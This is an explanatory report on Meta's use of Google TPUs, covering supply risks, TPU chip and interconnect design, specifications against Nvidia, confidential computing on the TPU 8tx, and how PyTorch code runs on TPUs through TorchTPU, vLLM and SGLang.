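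Delays in Meta's own chips are the least convincing of these explanations on current evidence. The July memo suggests the chips are not late, although a company's internal memo may be optimistic. But MTIA could have led Meta to TPUs even if it was on schedule. A chip due to enter production in September 2026 could not help a team that needed to develop models in February. The full Broadcom commitment of a little over 1 gigawatt would also cover only a small part of the 14 gigawatts Meta wants, so Meta would need other companies' chips even if Iris went perfectly.

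### Renting from a rival

Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Google competes for many of the same advertisers, and it also competes with Meta in AI models and assistants. If Meta starts selling computing power, it will compete with Google Cloud as well.

Large technology companies often do business with their rivals. Meta also rents hundreds of thousands of general-purpose Graviton processors from Amazon, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Inks Deal to Use Amazon’s Graviton Processors for AI* (2026), and Amazon has a large advertising business and its own AI models. The usual reasoning is that refusing would only lose the supplier income, because the customer could buy from someone else. That reasoning is weaker during a shortage, when the supplier could use the chips itself.

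The biggest risk for Meta is probably that Google also needs TPUs for its own Gemini models, and if it runs short it will have to decide whose work comes first. A good contract would protect Meta's existing capacity, but it might not guarantee more when Meta needs it, or a renewal at a similar price. Google also designs each new TPU, and will presumably give its own models' needs more weight than Meta's.

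Meta would also depend on Google for fixes to the compiler and system software, though it can change TorchTPU on its own. And Google could get some idea of how quickly Meta's AI products are growing from how much capacity Meta orders and when, even if it never sees Meta's data or models.

The Crux lease would cover less than 3% of Meta's planned computing, so losing it would hurt particular products but not the whole company. Meta would rent three-quarters of Crux's 2027 capacity, so Crux would also depend on Meta. That gives Meta some influence over Crux, though less over Google.

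The risk will grow if Meta builds an important product around TPUs. Its engineers could move the models back to Nvidia or AMD chips, but retuning them would take time. Meta would also need enough spare GPUs to run them, which could be the bigger obstacle in a shortage.

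## What does a buyer of a TPU system install?

A buyer of a TPU system installs racks of liquid-cooled TPUs, the ordinary processors that feed them data, the cables and optical switches that join the chips, and Google's system software. In late 2026 the chips are most likely Ironwoods. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists Ironwood as generally available and all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon." So the TPUs that served Meta's models in October were probably Ironwoods too, although Google could have given such a large customer early access to newer chips.

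### Memory

A TPU keeps a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. How fast the processor can read this memory often matters more than how fast it can multiply.

A model that uses 100 billion weights for every token and stores them in FP4, a 4-bit number format, needs 50 gigabytes for those weights. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists the TPU 8i's peak rates as 8,601 gigabytes read per second and 10.1 petaflops in FP4, where a petaflop is a million billion operations per second. To write one token, the chip has to read all 50 gigabytes, which takes about 5.8 milliseconds, and do about 200 billion operations, which takes only 0.02 milliseconds. With a single user, the multipliers would be idle more than 99% of the time. But the chip can use each weight it reads for many users, and with about 290 users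 at once, the reading and the arithmetic would take equal time. Real chips don't reach either peak, but inference engines still group requests together so that each read serves many users.

The processor also has its own much smaller and faster memory, called SRAM. The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes, three times as much as Ironwood. Google increased the amount partly for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each token. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that this keeps a model's active working set entirely on the chip. But the SRAM can hold only a small part of a large model at any moment, because the chip's HBM is 750 times larger.

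### A multiplication, cycle by cycle

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in the matrix unit, a grid of multipliers that each hold one weight. Inputs move through the grid from left to right, and running totals move from top to bottom. Engineers call this a systolic array because the data moves in regular pulses, like blood pumped by the heart.

A two-by-two grid is enough to show how it works. Say a layer has two neurons, the first with weights 2 and 4 and the second with weights 3 and 5. Two users send requests. User A's input is the pair 5 and 6, and user B's is 7 and 8. In matrix form, the calculation is:

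(5 6; 7 8) × (2 3; 4 5) = (34 45; 46 61)

Each column of the grid holds one neuron's weights. The top row receives the first number of each input, and the bottom row receives the second number one cycle later.

| Cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 3) | Bottom left (weight 4) | Bottom right (weight 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 2 = 10 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** | idle |
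| 3 | idle | 7 × 3 = 21 | 14 + 8 × 4 = **46** | 15 + 6 × 5 = **45** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 21 + 8 × 5 = **61** |

In cycle 1, the top left multiplier computes 10, then passes the 10 down and the input, 5, to the right. The bottom row starts one cycle late so that, in cycle 2, the 10 reaches the bottom left multiplier together with user A's second number, 6. That multiplier adds 6 × 4 to the 10 and produces 34, the first neuron's result for user A. The other three results come out of the bottom row in the same way.

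The grid did eight multiplications but read only four inputs from memory, because it used each input twice. Google's first TPU had a 256-by-256 grid, which reads each input once and uses it in 256 multiplications. This saves a lot of energy as well as time.

The idle cells in the table show a drawback of this design. A grid with n rows and n columns needs M + 2n − 2 cycles to process M inputs, and each multiplier works for only M of them. In the example, M and n are both 2, so the job takes four cycles and each multiplier is busy for two of them. In a 256-by-256 grid, each multiplier would work for one cycle in 511 with a single input, and about 95% of the time with 10,000 inputs. The chip can reduce this idle time by starting the next job before the last one has finished, but a systolic array still works best on big, regular batches.

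### The other parts of the chip

The matrix unit only multiplies and adds. The vector unit handles most of the remaining arithmetic, such as applying activation functions or turning a list of scores into probabilities. It processes each number in a list separately, with many processed in parallel. If a layer needs 80 microseconds of matrix work and 20 of vector work, it takes 100 microseconds if the units run one after the other, and as little as 80 if their work overlaps. Gupta and Mugazambi say that Google rebalanced the vector unit in the TPU 8t to increase this overlap.

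SparseCores handle data lookups for recommendation models, which are especially relevant to Meta. These models store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user, post or product. To rank one person's feed, a model has to fetch many embeddings from enormous tables spread over many chips. Matrix units are very poorly suited to these fetches because the memory locations are unpredictable, so Google gives the work to a separate SparseCore.

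Ironwood has four SparseCores, and the TPU 8t also has them. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that in the TPU 8i, Google replaced them with a circuit that combines partial results from the chip's cores, which cuts the delay for that step by up to a factor of five. This helps a language model write each token sooner. But without SparseCores, the 8i is probably a poor choice for the systems that rank posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, so Ironwood or the 8t would be a better fit if Meta wanted to move those systems to TPUs.

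### How Google joins the chips

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, and the way they are connected affects how long each waits for the others' results. A full pod of directly linked TPUs has 9,216 chips with Ironwood and 9,600 with the later TPU 8t. Customers who don't need a whole pod can use a slice of one.

Ironwood and the TPU 8t use a three-dimensional torus. If we imagine the chips as points in a block, each has a direct link to its neighbors on the left and right, in front and behind, and above and below. The links wrap around, so a chip on the right face of the block connects to the one opposite it on the left face. Data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between.

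Because of the wraparound, the longest trip along any dimension is half its length. In a block of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, 1,024 in all, the farthest chip is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps away, and an average trip is about 8 steps. These distances are fine for much of the traffic in training, because chips can pass data between neighbors. For example, to add up the weight adjustments that all the chips have computed, each chip can add its own numbers to those from one neighbor and pass the total to the next. Each transfer is one step long, and all the links are in use at once.

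A torus is worse for a mixture of experts, a design that many of the largest language models use. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Engineers put the experts on different chips, so any chip may have to send data to any other, and the user has to wait for the slowest transfer. In ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026), Vahdat admits that Google's default way of connecting chips "didn't support latency, it supported throughput, it supported bandwidth."

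Google therefore gave the TPU 8i another layout, which it calls Boardfly. Each board holds four chips, copper cables connect every board in a group of eight to the other seven, and optical links join 36 groups into a pod. A pod has 36 × 8 × 4 = 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active at a time and the rest are presumably spares. The longest path between two chips falls from 16 steps to 7, and Google claims up to 50% lower latency for models that need a lot of communication between chips.

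Both layouts rely on optical circuit switches, which change the connections between fibers. In a design Google has published, tiny mirrors tilt to steer light from one fiber into another. The mirrors are too slow to redirect individual messages, so the operator sets them before a job begins and changes them when something breaks. Ironwood's building block is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, 64 in all, and a pod has 144 cubes. If a chip fails, the switches can connect a spare cube in place of the one containing it, without anyone moving a cable.

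### Nvidia's rack of 72 GPUs

Nvidia's GB300 and Rubin systems instead connect each of the 72 GPUs in a rack to a set of switch chips, so data can go from any GPU to any other through a single switch. A GB300 GPU can send about 900 gigabytes a second, all of it to one other GPU if necessary. An Ironwood chip can send about 600, but it has to divide that among six neighbors.

Nvidia's disadvantage is that its fast links connect only the GPUs within a rack. Traffic to another rack has to use a separate network, which gives each GB300 GPU about 100 gigabytes a second, a ninth of its speed inside the rack. A TPU's direct links can carry traffic to thousands of other chips.

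A bigger group of connected chips is mainly useful for training. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 gigabytes in FP4, and a GB300 rack has more than 20,000 gigabytes of HBM, so one rack has plenty of room for the model and its users' conversations. A company that serves such a model to millions of people can run many copies on many racks. During training, all the chips work on the same copy and must keep exchanging results. A pod of 9,216 chips can keep much more of that traffic on fast links than a rack can.

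Nvidia's rack should generally suit mixture-of-experts models that fit within 72 GPUs, and the torus should suit very large training runs and recommendation models with huge tables. The TPU 8i is Google's attempt to compete on mixture-of-experts models with a group about 14 times as large. These expectations come from the designs, and measured results also depend heavily on software.

### The specifications side by side

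The table gives peak figures for one chip, or for one package where the maker sells two chips together as a unit.

| System | FP8 petaflops | FP4 petaflops | HBM (gigabytes) | HBM bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Largest directly connected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 4.6 | No native FP4 | 192 | 7.4 | 9,216 |
| TPU 8t | About 6.3 (derived) | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 | 9,600 |
| TPU 8i | Not stated | 10.1 | 288 | 8.6 | 1,152 |
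| TPU 8tx | About 6.3 (derived) | 12.6 | 216 | Not stated | Not stated |
| TPU 8i Max | Not stated | About 20.2 (derived) | Not stated | About 17.2 (derived) | Not stated |
| Nvidia GB300 | 5 | 15 | 288 | 8 | 72 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 50 for inference, 35 for training | 288 | 22 | 72 |

Most of these figures come from Google's and Nvidia's published specifications. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, and Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* estimates its performance by doubling the 8i's figures. The 8tx uses the same chip as the 8t. Its compute and memory figures come from the Taiwanese outlet INSIDE, as cited in TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. The FP8 figures for the 8t and 8tx are half their FP4 figures, based on Gupta and Mugazambi's statement that FP4 doubles the matrix unit's speed.

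One of Google's claims about the TPU 8t looks better than it is because it compares figures in different number formats. Vahdat says that an 8t pod has nearly three times the compute of the previous generation, and its 121 exaflops is 2.8 times Ironwood's 42.5. But the 121 is an FP4 figure, while Ironwood's is FP8, as a summary on daily.dev specifies. In FP8, an 8t pod would have about 60 exaflops, or 1.4 times as much as an Ironwood pod. Pichai's statement that the 8t has three times Ironwood's processing power probably rests on the same comparison. A customer can get the full gain only if its model stays accurate in FP4. The 8t also reads its memory slightly more slowly than Ironwood does.

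A single Nvidia Rubin GPU has about five times the FP4 compute of a TPU 8i and more than twice its memory bandwidth. The 8i Max would narrow the compute gap, as Tom's Hardware writes, but it would still have only 40% of Rubin's peak compute. Rubin isn't necessarily the better purchase, because it uses more power and very likely costs more, and a buyer cares about the output of the whole system for the money.

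Delivery dates for the newer TPUs are uncertain. In April, Vahdat promised that the 8t and 8i would be generally available later in 2026, while The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gave late 2027 as the target. Google's own date is probably the better guide, but Google had not confirmed a release on its product page when it added the 8tx and 8i Max there in November. Those two arrive in 2027, according to Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips to Widen Its Challenge* (2026).

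### In the customer's building

For years, Google designed TPUs together with their racks and the buildings that housed them, so a customer's data center may lack things that Google assumed would be there.

The most obvious requirements are power and cooling. At about 1,085 watts each, 64 Ironwoods in a rack would draw about 69 kilowatts. Many older data centers supply 10 kilowatts or less to each rack. The eighth generation also needs liquid cooling, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. The building needs pipes, pumps and a unit that transfers heat from the racks to the building's water supply. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks draw even more power and also need liquid cooling, so a company that has prepared a hall for them has already done much of this work.

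A buyer can install less than a whole pod. A system of 1,024 Ironwoods would fill 16 racks and draw about 1.1 megawatts. For any system larger than one rack, the buyer has to install fiber. If it wants to be able to rearrange the torus as Google does, it also has to install optical circuit switches, which few companies outside Google have experience with.

The host processors prepare data and send work to the TPUs. In the 8t and 8i, they are Google's Axion chips, which use the Arm instruction set, so programs compiled for the more common x86 processors from Intel and AMD won't run on them directly. This is usually a minor problem for AI code in Python, but it can be a nuisance for older in-house tools.

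Google may also supply storage to buyers, since Kurian counts it among the parts of a TPU system, according to Haranas. Google advertises ten times faster storage access for the TPU 8t than for Ironwood. Gupta and Mugazambi attribute this partly to Managed Lustre, a storage service in Google's cloud, so it is unclear whether buyers would get the same speed.

The buyer also needs software that assigns chips to jobs and restarts work after a failure. In Google's cloud, customers can use Google Kubernetes Engine and Cluster Director for this. Vahdat says the eighth generation offers "bare metal" access, which lets a customer run its own software directly on the machines. A company like Meta, which has its own cluster software and the engineers to adapt it, would probably prefer bare metal access.

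Google has said very little about who operates and updates a system after delivery. The customer presumably runs it day to day and gets software updates from Google. But Kurian hasn't said publicly who replaces a broken chip, how quickly Google must send parts, or whether Google's staff can log in remotely.

Maintenance matters because large systems break often. Suppose that each chip fails once every five years on average, which is an invented but plausible rate. A pod of 9,216 chips would then have about five failures a day. Google designed the TPU 8t to target more than 97% "goodput," the share of time that the chips spend on useful training. It plans to reach that target with constant monitoring and switches that automatically route around failures. Even at 97%, a 30-day training run would lose about 22 hours. The target is also for systems that Google runs itself, so a customer with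 less experience could do worse.

Nvidia has an advantage here because it sells standard platforms that many server makers build and many companies already know how to run. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* (2026) that Nvidia engineers its systems for broad deployment, while Google or other experts mostly manage TPUs. He said this in April, before Google had announced any deliveries to customers' own buildings, but a few months of deliveries would hardly have changed that difference.

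### Confidential computing on the TPU 8tx

Google designed the TPU 8tx for customers who don't want a data center's operator to be able to see their data. Encryption already protects data stored on a disk or sent over a network. But a computer normally has to decrypt data in memory to work on it, and an administrator with enough access, or an intruder using the administrator's account, could then copy it. Confidential computing uses hardware to try to protect data while the computer is working on it.

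The 8tx uses fifth-generation EPYC processors from AMD as its hosts. Their Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) feature encrypts the memory of each customer's virtual machine with a key that the operator's software can't read. The system has to extend that protection to the TPUs, because the model runs there. TechRadar reports, citing AMD, that the host checks each TPU's identity and security settings before letting it read protected memory. Prompts, weights and intermediate results are encrypted in the host's memory and on their way to the TPU.

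How data is protected inside the TPU is less clear. AMD describes hardware isolation there, and 박 (2026), in *AMD, 구글 AI 반도체에 서버용 CPU 공급…AI 인프라 협력 확대*, similarly reports encryption in the host and hardware-level protection during the computation. Isolation keeps other programs from reaching the data, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the data in the TPU's own HBM is encrypted. TechRadar notes that key security details are still unpublished.

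Google hasn't directly explained why it chose AMD over its own Axion. TechRadar finds a likely reason in Google's documentation, which shows that all of Google Cloud's confidential virtual machines run on AMD or Intel processors, not Axion. AMD also says that Google's security experts have reviewed its security firmware in depth. To use Axion, Google would have had to build and test an equivalent system first, delaying a product that customers will buy only if they trust it. AMD's processors also run x86 software, which banks and government agencies have a lot of. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) lists this compatibility among the benefits. Neither reason rules out Intel, so Google may have chosen AMD over Intel because of price or supply.

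The 8tx could protect a customer from a curious or dishonest data center employee, from other customers on the same machines, and from an intruder who controls the operator's software. It could also protect a company that owns a model. An AI lab could let a bank run the lab's model in the bank's own building without the bank's staff being able to copy the weights. This makes the 8tx more useful outside Google's data centers than inside them. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, has said that select customers will be able to install it in their own data centers.

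Lohmeyer also argued that the technology lowers the risk from people with physical access, even in other companies' facilities. In October 2025, however, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's memory and its processor, to extract secrets from machines protected by AMD's and Intel's technology. According to AMD, SEV is not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. An attacker would need time alone with an open server, so locks, cameras and trustworthy technicians remain necessary.

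Confidential computing also doesn't protect against a stolen password or a badly written program that reveals data to its own users, and it doesn't stop the operator from switching the machines off. EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026) reports that the cloud provider or server maker has to enable AMD's security features, so a customer should check that they are on.

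Meta would get only part of the benefit if it rented an 8tx from Google. The hardware could stop Google's data center staff from reading Meta's models, which is useful because Google is a rival. But Google designs the TPU and writes its system software, so Meta would still have to trust that Google had built the protection properly.

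## How does software written for Nvidia chips run on a TPU?

Most AI software for Nvidia chips is written in PyTorch, and TorchTPU can run it on a TPU, often after changing a single word. Making it run fast usually takes more work. Engineers have to replace any part written directly in Nvidia's CUDA, because CUDA code doesn't run on TPUs.

### Why PyTorch and TPUs were a poor match

PyTorch normally runs in eager mode, so it carries out each operation as soon as Python reaches that line. A researcher can stop the program anywhere, print a result and let the next step depend on it. This works well on GPUs because Nvidia's libraries contain a ready-made kernel for almost every operation. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, and most GPU kernels accept inputs of many sizes.

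Google designed XLA, the compiler for TPUs, to work on whole programs. XLA takes a graph, which lists many operations and how their results feed into one another, and compiles it before anything runs. With the complete graph, XLA can merge operations, plan where to store every number in memory, and have chips exchange results while they compute. But it generally needs the exact shape of every tensor in advance. A tensor is a grid of numbers, such as a matrix, and its shape is its size in each dimension.

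JAX programmers write code that fits these requirements, but ordinary PyTorch code often doesn't. "Getting access through PyTorch has always been difficult," Lee Howes, an engineering lead at Google, said in The Stack.

### PyTorch/XLA and TorchAX

PyTorch/XLA, from 2020, was Google's first way to run PyTorch programs on TPUs. *LazyTensor* (Suhan, Libenzi and colleagues, 2021) describes the technique behind it. When a program multiplied two tensors, PyTorch/XLA only recorded the operation and returned a placeholder. When the program reached a marked point or needed an actual number, for example to print it, PyTorch/XLA compiled everything it had recorded, ran it, and kept the compiled version. A training loop repeats the same operations thousands of times, so ideally PyTorch/XLA had to compile them only once.

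Programmers had to add the marks themselves and learn which harmless-looking lines would interrupt the recording. A new tensor shape also meant a new compilation. PyTorch's own guide warned that frequent compilation would slow training, and *Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia* warns newcomers that "dynamic shapes are the enemy." In a bad case that Gornshtein reports in *Graph Recompilation Hell on torch_xla*, the first training step took 18 minutes and the second took 1.5 seconds, but the fortieth took 73 seconds because something had changed. By step 1,000, the team had spent more time compiling than training.

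Simpson also faults PyTorch/XLA for lacking eager execution. The original design did lack it, but later versions had an experimental eager mode, which reduced performance, according to PyTorch's documentation. PyTorch/XLA also required every chip in a job to run identical code. Ordinary PyTorch programs often break that rule because one process does extra work, such as writing the log.

TorchAX instead hands the computing to JAX. A TorchAX tensor looks like a PyTorch tensor but holds a JAX array, according to the developer guide for vLLM, an inference engine. TorchAX replaces each of the model's operations with one or more JAX operations, so the model's code can stay in PyTorch while the TPU runs it through JAX's more mature software. When vLLM switched from PyTorch/XLA to this method, its throughput rose by about 20% with no change to the models, according to its announcement.

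But the result was a JAX program with PyTorch on the surface. PyTorch code often changes data in place, while JAX functions take inputs and return new outputs, so vLLM had to pass the model's weights and stored conversations into JAX at every step and collect the updated ones afterward. It also had to bypass PyTorch's compiler interface. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) write in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that these translation layers caused many problems, which led Google and the PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang developers to collaborate on TorchTPU.

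### A small program on TorchTPU

The program below multiplies the same two matrices as the earlier systolic array example, subtracts 40 from each result and replaces negative numbers with zero.

```python
import torch

device = "tpu"   # on an Nvidia GPU: "cuda"

x = torch.tensor([[5., 6.], [7., 8.]], device=device)
w = torch.tensor([[2., 3.], [4., 5.]], device=device)

y = torch.relu(x @ w - 40)
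print(y.cpu())
```

The multiplication gives 34, 45, 46 and 61. The subtraction turns these into −6, 5, 6 and 21, and the last operation, `relu`, replaces the −6 with 0. The program prints the same result on either chip, though larger calculations can show tiny rounding differences.

PyTorch accepts the word "tpu" because of PrivateUse1, a slot that its developers reserved for outside hardware. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* explains that a chip maker can use the slot to register its own tensors, memory management and operations. TorchTPU does this for the TPU, so `x` is an ordinary PyTorch tensor stored in the TPU's memory.

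When Python reaches `x @ w`, PyTorch checks which device holds the tensors and passes the multiplication to TorchTPU. TorchTPU translates it from ATen, PyTorch's internal set of basic operations, into StableHLO, a standard format that the XLA compiler accepts. XLA compiles the operation for the shapes of these tensors, and the TPU runs it. TorchTPU caches the compiled version, so the next multiplication of two-by-two matrices can start without compiling.

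In the default mode, which Google calls Strict, TorchTPU handles the multiplication, the subtraction and `relu` one at a time. Python hands over each operation and moves on without waiting for the TPU to finish. It only has to wait at `y.cpu()`, which copies the finished numbers back to the host computer. A slower Debug mode waits after every operation so that an error shows up at the line that caused it.

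Strict mode wastes memory traffic. The TPU writes 34, 45, 46 and 61 to its HBM, reads them back to subtract 40, writes the results, and reads those back for `relu`. The extra traffic hardly matters for four numbers, but a real layer produces millions. In DeferAndFuse mode, TorchTPU briefly holds operations back and gives XLA several at once. XLA can then merge all three operations into one program that reads `x` and `w`, does the arithmetic and writes only the final result.

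Programmers can also put the calculation in a function and mark it with `torch.compile`, PyTorch's standard command for compiling code. PyTorch developer ezyang (2025) explains that compilation starts when the program first calls the function, and that the program waits for it to finish. A PyTorch component named TorchDynamo captures the function's operations as a graph. TorchTPU converts the graph into StableHLO, and XLA turns the StableHLO code into a TPU program.

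Toulme describes the last part of this process on a TPU. XLA first works on high-level operations such as "multiply these matrices," then breaks them into low-level ones that refer to particular parts of the chip. Finally, it packs the low-level operations into bundles, each containing the instructions for several of the chip's units in a single cycle.

On an Nvidia GPU, `torch.compile` normally uses a compiler called Inductor, which produces kernels in the Triton language. For TPUs, Google's engineers chose XLA instead because it had been used on them for years and could already overlap computation with communication between chips. Support based on XLA was also quicker to build because it reused much of their work on eager mode.

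The choice of mode makes a large difference to speed. Google and Meta engineers gave these times, in seconds, in a presentation at PyTorch Conference Europe in 2026:

| Model and task | Debug | Strict | DeferAndFuse | `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights), training step | 2.9 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), one forward pass | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
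| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), training step | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), training step on 8 TPUs | 48 | 40 | 25 | 25 |

Compiling made the small Gemma model run almost 14 times as fast as it did in Strict mode. In the test on eight TPUs, compiling was no better than DeferAndFuse, so developers can't assume it always helps.

A script that trains on many chips needs a few more changes. In an example from the same Google presentation, a Llama training script needs changes to three lines, which only name the device or the software that connects the chips. These changes don't convert code written in CUDA or Triton. If a company's model relies on its own CUDA kernel, an engineer has to write a TPU version or use standard PyTorch operations that do the same thing more slowly.

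### What worked at the October release

At release, TorchTPU supported about 450 ATen operations, including all the core ones that the main types of neural network need for training. This count understates the coverage because it leaves out operations that PyTorch can build from others. A program that uses an unsupported operation stops with an error instead of silently running that step on the much slower CPU.

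Simpson reports that the team had validated TorchTPU on the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, including language, speech and image models. By the time of the earlier presentation, Google and Meta had tried 4,315 models, and 2,968 of them (69%) ran on both a CPU and a TPU. Only 308 of the failures were due to missing operations or bugs. The other 1,039 came from problems with the test scripts, the test system or the models themselves, so the 69% understates how well TorchTPU worked at that point.

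These tests show that a model runs, but making it run fast is much harder. Downloads are also a poor guide to what large companies use, because small and old models are downloaded so often. The tests are useful to a researcher who wants to try something on a TPU, but less so to a company that plans to serve a model with a trillion weights.

TorchTPU also lets programmers supply their own kernels, written in Pallas or Helion. Pallas is Google's language for TPU kernels and gives the programmer control over how data moves between the chip's memories. Helion, PyTorch's kernel language, is more automatic. The programmer describes the work on one tile, or small block, of the data, and Helion turns that description into Pallas code for the TPU. According to PyTorch, Helion tries different tile sizes to find the one that best overlaps computation with memory transfers.

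*TPU 위의 Helion*, a post from the Korean PyTorch user group, reports that a Helion attention kernel reached about 79% of the peak speed of one Ironwood core. That is a very good result, although attention kernels get more tuning than almost any others.

### Why a program can run but still be slow

TorchTPU's developers have been open about two causes of slow programs, changing shapes and models designed for GPUs.

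XLA still needs fixed shapes when it is used through PyTorch/XLA. If a model gets a text of 1,100 tokens and then one of 1,101, it may need a second compiled program. The usual remedy is to pad inputs up to a few standard sizes. If texts can have up to 8,192 tokens, ten compiled programs cover every possible length, with sizes doubling from 16 to 8,192. But a text of 1,100 tokens must then be padded to 2,048, so 46% of the positions are padding.

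Some operations have no fixed output size. If a program asks for only the positive numbers in a list, the size of the result isn't known until the TPU has run the operation. The host computer has to wait for that size before it can continue, and the code may have to be compiled again for each new size. This is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, because PyTorch code for them often uses such operations to select the tokens for each expert.

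Google's planned solution is bounded dynamism, in which XLA compiles a single program that handles every size up to a limit. In April, Google described it as work in progress. Google Cloud's *PyTorch on Cloud TPU* now lists dynamic shape bounds among TorchTPU's features, but says only that they reduce recompilation. An independent user who tested TorchTPU in November still found that fixed shapes worked best and that each new shape required a full recompilation.

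Models designed for GPUs can run inefficiently on a TPU because of the size of its matrix unit. Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, splits its work among many "heads," each handling lists of numbers that are often 64 or 128 long. Ironwood's matrix unit is 256 multipliers wide, and XLA fills the unused part with zeros. Heads of 128 can therefore use at most half of the unit in the attention step, and heads of 64 at most a quarter. A GPU loses almost no capacity to this padding because it multiplies in smaller tiles.

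Google recommends attention heads with a dimension of 128 or 256. Meta trains its own models, so it can follow that advice in its next one. A company that downloads a finished model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has a head dimension of 64, would have to retrain it to change the head size.

TorchTPU, unlike PyTorch/XLA, allows code that differs slightly between chips. However, two chips running different programs could end up waiting for each other forever when they try to exchange data. TorchTPU prevents this in eager mode by putting each exchange into a small program of its own, but this gives XLA less chance to overlap the exchange with other work.

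In *From CUDA and JAX to TorchTPU*, Lukyanenko (2026) moved the training of a small puzzle-solving model from Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, to four TPU v6e chips, the generation before Ironwood. Lukyanenko had to drop four GPU programming habits before the code would run. The first working version took 234.8 seconds for each round of training, compared with 142.7 seconds on the A100.

Changing one setting to turn on DeferAndFuse cut the time to 176.5 seconds. Attention took most of the remaining time. The model's attention heads were only 32 numbers wide and its inputs only 51 tokens long, so each attention multiplication filled about 2.5% of the matrix unit. Attention ran at 3 trillion operations a second on a chip that reached 361 trillion on large matrices. With rewritten attention code, a round took 132 seconds, slightly less than on the A100.

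Lukyanenko also ported a JAX search program, which already ran on TPUs, to TorchTPU. The first version was 5.7 times slower than the JAX one, but the final version was 25% faster than JAX on the same eight chips. So PyTorch code doesn't have to be slower than JAX on a TPU, at least for this program.

The model has only 3.4 million weights, which makes it an unusually poor fit for a TPU, so the first slowdown was probably worse than most users would see. The comparison was also between four TPUs and one older GPU, so it doesn't show which chip is the better value. Lukyanenko's account is still useful because AI coding agents did nearly all the work. Lukyanenko chose what to port and how to judge the result, while Claude Code and Codex wrote the code and looked for the slow parts.

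### What an inference engine does

Meta reportedly uses TPUs in production through SGLang, an inference engine, so SGLang's quality matters more to Meta than how easily a small script runs on a TPU.

The engines SGLang and vLLM use continuous batching, which means that when one request in a group finishes, a waiting request takes its place while the others continue. Suppose four users ask questions whose answers will be 10, 20, 50 and 400 tokens long. If the engine waited for the whole group to finish before starting new requests, three of the four places would be empty most of the time. With continuous batching, the engine fills the first place as soon as the 10-token answer is complete.

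It also manages the KV cache, the stored attention results for every token so far. The cache gets large. If a model has 60 layers and each layer stores 16 lists of 128 one-byte numbers per token, the cache takes about 123 kilobytes per token, or 1.2 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. A hundred such conversations would need 123 of the 192 gigabytes of HBM on an Ironwood chip, before counting the model's weights.

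*vLLM vs. SGLang* (Clyburn, 2026) compares the engines partly by how they handle this cache. vLLM became known for PagedAttention, which divides the cache into small pages and assigns them as a conversation grows. Without it, an engine might reserve space for the longest possible conversation and leave most of it empty. SGLang became known for RadixAttention, which finds requests that begin with the same text and stores that part only once. If a thousand users of a chatbot share the same 2,000-token instructions, the model processes those instructions only once. Each engine now has both abilities in some form.

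Serving a model to many users is harder on a TPU than on a GPU because the number of users and tokens changes at almost every step, while XLA, the TPU's compiler, needs fixed input shapes. Serving engines therefore round each batch up to a standard size, and vLLM runs the model with many input shapes at startup so that users don't have to wait for the compiler.

### How SGLang and vLLM moved to PyTorch on TPUs

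In February 2025, a small team of Google employees and vLLM contributors began building a TPU version of vLLM with PyTorch/XLA. They made it much faster within a few months, but had trouble with low-level tuning. The next version used JAX for everything. It ran the JAX version of a model if someone had written one for TPUs, and otherwise used TorchAX to run the PyTorch version.

SGLang's developers went further and wrote a separate engine, which LMSYS's *SGLang-Jax* (2025) describes as "built entirely on Jax and XLA." This gave them direct access to Google's best-developed software, but they then had two engines to maintain, and SemiAnalysis notes that the two diverged. Whenever someone improved the main version of SGLang, someone else had to rewrite the improvement in JAX.

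SGLang's documentation shows the gap. It lists quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, as still in development for the JAX version. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. The JAX version supports this for only two model families, Qwen3 and Llama.

The TorchTPU versions of vLLM and SGLang keep most of each engine unchanged. Google Cloud says both use the standard scheduler, cache manager and interface for outside programs, with TorchTPU and Pallas kernels underneath. Most models run from the same PyTorch code as on a GPU. vLLM packages its version as a plugin, so a company that already uses vLLM on GPUs can keep its setup and monitoring. Google plans to retire the TorchAX route, while SGLang still offers its JAX engine alongside the new one.

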